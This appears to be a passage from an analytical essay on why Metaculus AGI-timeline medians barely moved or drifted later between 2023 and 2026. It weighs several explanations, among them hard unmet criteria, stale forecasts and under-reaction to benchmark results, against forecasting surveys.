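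If the probability of AGI by a fixed year keeps rising while AGI fails to arrive, forecasters have therefore either received a run of news pointing to earlier AGI that they could not have expected, or been too slow to believe earlier news. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023 − 2026* adds that other people's past revisions are also evidence. If those revisions suggest which way a forecaster's own estimate is about to move, the forecaster should change it now.

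The general AI question allows one rough test of this kind. Its median was 4 April 2030 in February 2025 and 15 April 2030 in November 2026. The February 2025 forecast put about a quarter of the probability on dates before November 2026. Once those dates had passed without AGI, the chance of AGI by April 2030 should have fallen from a half to about a third if there had been no other news. It was still about a half, so forecasters had become considerably more optimistic although the median barely moved.

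The human-parity question suits this test because it already has a fixed year, but its forecast is too close to 100% for changes to show clearly. Odds make them a little clearer. The forecast fell from 97.5% in Anthony's copy of October 2024 to 96% in the one from November 2025, which cut the odds by more than a third, from 39:1 to 24:1. That fits the later medians of 2025, but the number of forecasters doubled over the same months, so it isn't clear that anyone changed their mind.

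The Manifold market *Will AI progress surprise Metaculus?* defines a surprise as the odds on this question tripling within two months. A forecast of 50% would have to rise to 75%, while a forecast of 97.5% would only have to rise to 99.2%, a change most readers would not notice.

When the probability of AGI by a fixed year is further from 100%, a small change in it can accompany a large change in the median. The AI Futures Project reports that in 2018 Kokotajlo gave human-level AI a 30% chance of arriving by 2040, and in early 2020 he gave it 40%. Over the same period his median moved from roughly 2070 to 2050, although the project inferred the 2070 figure from the 30%. Both revisions describe the same change of view, although the twenty-year shift sounds larger than the ten-point one.

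### Less room to fall

Some of the flattening may come from measuring the change in years. The general AI median was about 35 years away in early 2022, 17 years away at the end of October 2022 and 8.5 years away in the spring of 2023. The first halving removed about 18 years and the second 8.5, and a third would remove only a little over four. If equally important news always cut the remaining time by the same proportion, it would move the forecast date by fewer years each time.

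The decline in remaining time slowed in proportional terms as well as in years, whereas this explanation implies that only the falls in years should have shrunk. Between spring 2023 and the end of 2024, the remaining time either stayed the same or fell by about a sixth, depending on which end-of-2024 reading is right. From spring 2023 to November 2026 it fell from 8.5 years to 3.4, or about one and a third halvings in three and a half years. The previous two halvings had taken roughly a year.

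Equally strong evidence may not always justify shortening the expected wait by the same proportion. If a forecaster learns that a task needs six months less work than they thought, the date should move six months earlier whether AGI is three years away or thirty. A proportional change fits news about the speed of progress better. A forecaster who learns that research is going twice as fast as they thought should halve the time they expect the remaining work to take.

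The passage of time also distorts the proportional measure more as the forecast date gets closer. It accounted for only about one of the 26 years by which the time remaining shrank in 2022 and 2023, but for nearly all of the fall from 5.1 years to 3.4 between February 2025 and November 2026.

The effect of scale is therefore a good reason not to compare the 2022 drop with the early 2025 drop in years alone, but it does not explain why a median would stop falling, let alone move later.

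### Expected releases

A forecaster's current probability should already reflect the models they expect companies to release, so it should change only when something surprises them, such as an unusually good model or a long delay. Ryan's argument about Gemini in 2023 relied on this idea.

This explanation is too easy to apply, because whenever a median fails to move after a release, someone can say that people expected it. Testing it requires forecasts of the models' abilities made before they came out.

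One source is a survey by the AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress, in which 421 people predicted what the best scores on five tests would be at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's review of 2025 is based on this survey.

| Test | Starting score, including o3 where available | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
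| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

On RE-Bench, a score of 1 matches a baseline set by human experts. The best systems went from well below that level to above it within a year, almost exactly as the median forecaster had predicted. The median forecast for FrontierMath was off by less than a point. Forecasters who expected these results had little reason to move their AGI dates earlier because of either test, however much the models had improved.

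This is fairly good evidence that models can improve a lot without surprising forecasters. It is weaker evidence about Metaculus, because the survey's participants came mainly through the AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so they may have expected more from the models of 2025 than the average Metaculus user did. Models also scored higher on OSWorld and Cybench than the participants had predicted, which should, if anything, have moved their forecasts towards earlier dates.

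If forecasters had already expected the releases, that can explain why a median stayed flat in 2025, but not why the general AI median moved to a date three years later. For that shift, forecasters would have had to be disappointed by something else, such as how reliably agents worked outside tests.

### Unmet criteria

A system has to pass every one of a question's tests, so the forecast date depends largely on the hardest one. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance that AI will meet the language and programming criteria of the general AI question by 2030, and a 55% chance that a robot will assemble the model car by then. If the two are independent, the chance of both is just under 50%. A better language model might raise the first figure to 99%, but the chance of both would rise only to 54%.

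This explanation predicts that language models should move the general AI median less as they approach the written criteria. By early 2025 they were close. Longterm Wiki summarises a LessWrong post from that February, which found AI nearest to the language and reasoning criteria and furthest behind on robotics and programming. A forecaster who agreed would not have changed their date much without news about robots.

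The weak AGI question doesn't require a robot, but some of its criteria are just as awkward. In comments on a Manifold market, *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader bet against it because of the game *Montezuma's Revenge* and the rule that a single unified system must meet all the criteria. Another objected that the Turing test was poorly defined and that ChatGPT had already passed some versions.

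According to Blockchain News, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, wrote on 14 February 2026 that models such as GPT-3 and GPT-4 had already met every criterion except the one about the 1984 video game. That is generous to the models, given the question's rules on the Turing test and SAT exams. But if he was right, the date depended mostly on when someone would train a general model to play the game. Companies have little financial reason to do that, and building a stronger model for programmers would not bring the date closer.

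The few forecasts about Montezuma's Revenge don't suggest that the game was a serious obstacle. Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) allows less than 30 minutes for learning the game, compared with 100 hours in the weak AGI question. In November 2025 its median was 29 April 2026, almost 18 months before the weak AGI median. But only 62 people had answered, and some of their forecasts may have been years old.

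The general AI median is a bigger problem for this explanation. It moved earlier by three years in 2026, when most of the famous results came from language models and agents. Forecasters may have expected those systems to speed up work on robots, or they may have ignored the question's robotics requirement.

Sarma and colleagues expect the narrow criteria to make Metaculus dates earlier than those in expert surveys with wider definitions. A site has to choose tests that somebody can check, and these tend to be easier than the broad human-level ability people mean by AGI. Even so, the list may contain one or two items that language models do little to satisfy, which could make the dates later.

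### Newcomers, old forecasts and weak rewards

Too few people seem to have joined for new sceptics to have moved the medians later without anyone changing their mind. The weak AGI question had 1,663 forecasters in July 2025 and about 1,800 by mid-2026, so newcomers made up about 8% of the total. Over the same period, the median moved almost a year later and then more than half of the way back.

Newcomers were a larger group on the general AI question. Metaculus showed 1,499 forecasters in February 2025, and Longterm Wiki's copy shows about 1,800 a year later. Over that year, the median moved from April 2030 to April 2033. The February 2025 curve gave roughly a 61% chance of AGI by April 2033. If the 300 newcomers had all put that chance at zero and nobody else had revised, the combined figure would still have been about 51%. Recent forecasts get extra weight, so newcomers could have contributed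 more than this, but they can't plausibly have produced the move unless existing forecasters also revised.

Old forecasts create a different problem, because the two AGI questions have been open since 2020 and a stale forecast on them can predate ChatGPT. Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, collected 7.2 million forecasts from five forecasting sites, including Metaculus, and observed that questions are often most active shortly after they open. The average question in the set they selected for study was open for about 70 days, so a stale forecast on such a question is only a few weeks old.

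Forecasts that people have not updated slow the median's movement. Someone who gave 2045 in 2021 and never returned still pulls the median slightly later, even if they now privately expect AGI in 2029. Giving recent forecasts more weight reduces this problem but makes the median depend on who returns. After o3, that may have been the people who were most impressed, and in an autumn with little news it may be those who want to correct a date that is about to pass. Old forecasts can therefore explain why the median responds late or only slightly, but they can't move it on their own, since it would stay the same indefinitely if nobody revised.

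Forecasters also gain little from keeping a distant forecast up to date. Sarma and colleagues make this point about prediction markets, where a bet on AGI ties up money until the question is settled. Metaculus users instead have to wait for their score, and the weak AGI question could in principle stay open until 2200. Anthony's page gives a "spot scoring time" of 20 January 2020, two days after the question opened. One of the site's scores depends on the forecast at that moment, so later revisions don't affect it.

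Weak rewards were probably not the main cause, since they should have made the medians slow to move throughout, and more so when AGI seemed decades away. But the general AI median moved fastest in 2022 and early 2023, when forecasters had the longest wait for a score. The weak AGI median hardly moved around GPT-5, when the median date was less than two years away and a careful forecast might soon have been rewarded. Forecasters seem to have other reasons for predicting AGI, such as interest in the subject or a reputation among other forecasters.

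### Under-reaction

The remaining explanation is that forecasters were wrong to leave their estimates roughly unchanged. They may have seen good evidence of faster progress and given it too little weight.

Todd's October 2026 review is the strongest support for this. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress the most, while AI researchers had underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were the main group to overestimate it. Most of what they had said would happen in six months took between six and 18 months.

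| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (competitive programming) | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that agents complete 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

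Todd's own forecasts on the first two measures were higher than most people's. Researchers' forecasts about mathematics were less accurate. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054, but it seems to have done so less than two years after the survey.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or the older, slower trend would return, so he often forecast something halfway between them. The faster trend continued. He also misread low scores. On many tests, steady progress multiplies a low score instead of adding to it, so a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. Forecasters who treat the first rise as a gain of only two percentage points will expect too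 little improvement the next year.

The first of these may not be a mistake. A forecaster who gives two trends equal chances should forecast something between them, which will look too slow if the faster trend continues and too fast if the slower one does. The four misses in the table are also closer to one surprise than to four, because the same fast trend lies behind them all.

The results in Epoch AI's review are more mixed, since the AI Digest's forecasters were close on most tests. They missed on Cybench partly because many thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores for hacking. They also expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. Many had assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, and it grew almost fivefold. Their forecast of public concern was too high. They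 expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did.

The two reviews differ even on the same test. At the start of 2025, the AI Digest's forecasters expected 40% on FrontierMath by the end of that year. In August, Todd expected 32% by the end of the following year. So under-reaction was not universal, since a group of people who followed AI closely largely avoided it on this test.

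Some older forecasts were also accurate, and others expected progress too soon. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares the predictions in a 2016 survey of AI experts with what had happened by 2023. AI won at poker and wrote passable school essays in the years the experts had predicted. It answered open-ended factual questions four years earlier than predicted, while some other milestones came late.

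Even if forecasters underestimated how well AI would score on the tests, their AGI dates weren't necessarily too late. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted higher scores than the rest and were slightly less accurate, though the difference could easily be chance. Epoch AI points out that two people can expect the same scores and disagree about AGI by decades if only one of them thinks the tests measure progress towards it. A Metaculus forecaster who doesn't think so could be astonished by the FrontierMath results and reasonably keep the same AGI date.

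Under-reaction alone also can't explain why a median moved later, because it only slows the move to earlier dates. But the passage of time pushes the date later unless forecasters give new models enough weight to offset it, and the two together may explain what happened to the general AI median in 2025. Todd had corrected both of his errors by the end of that year. If Metaculus users had made the same errors, they took a little longer to correct them. The general AI median was still April 2033 in late February 2026, then moved seven months earlier in the next few weeks.
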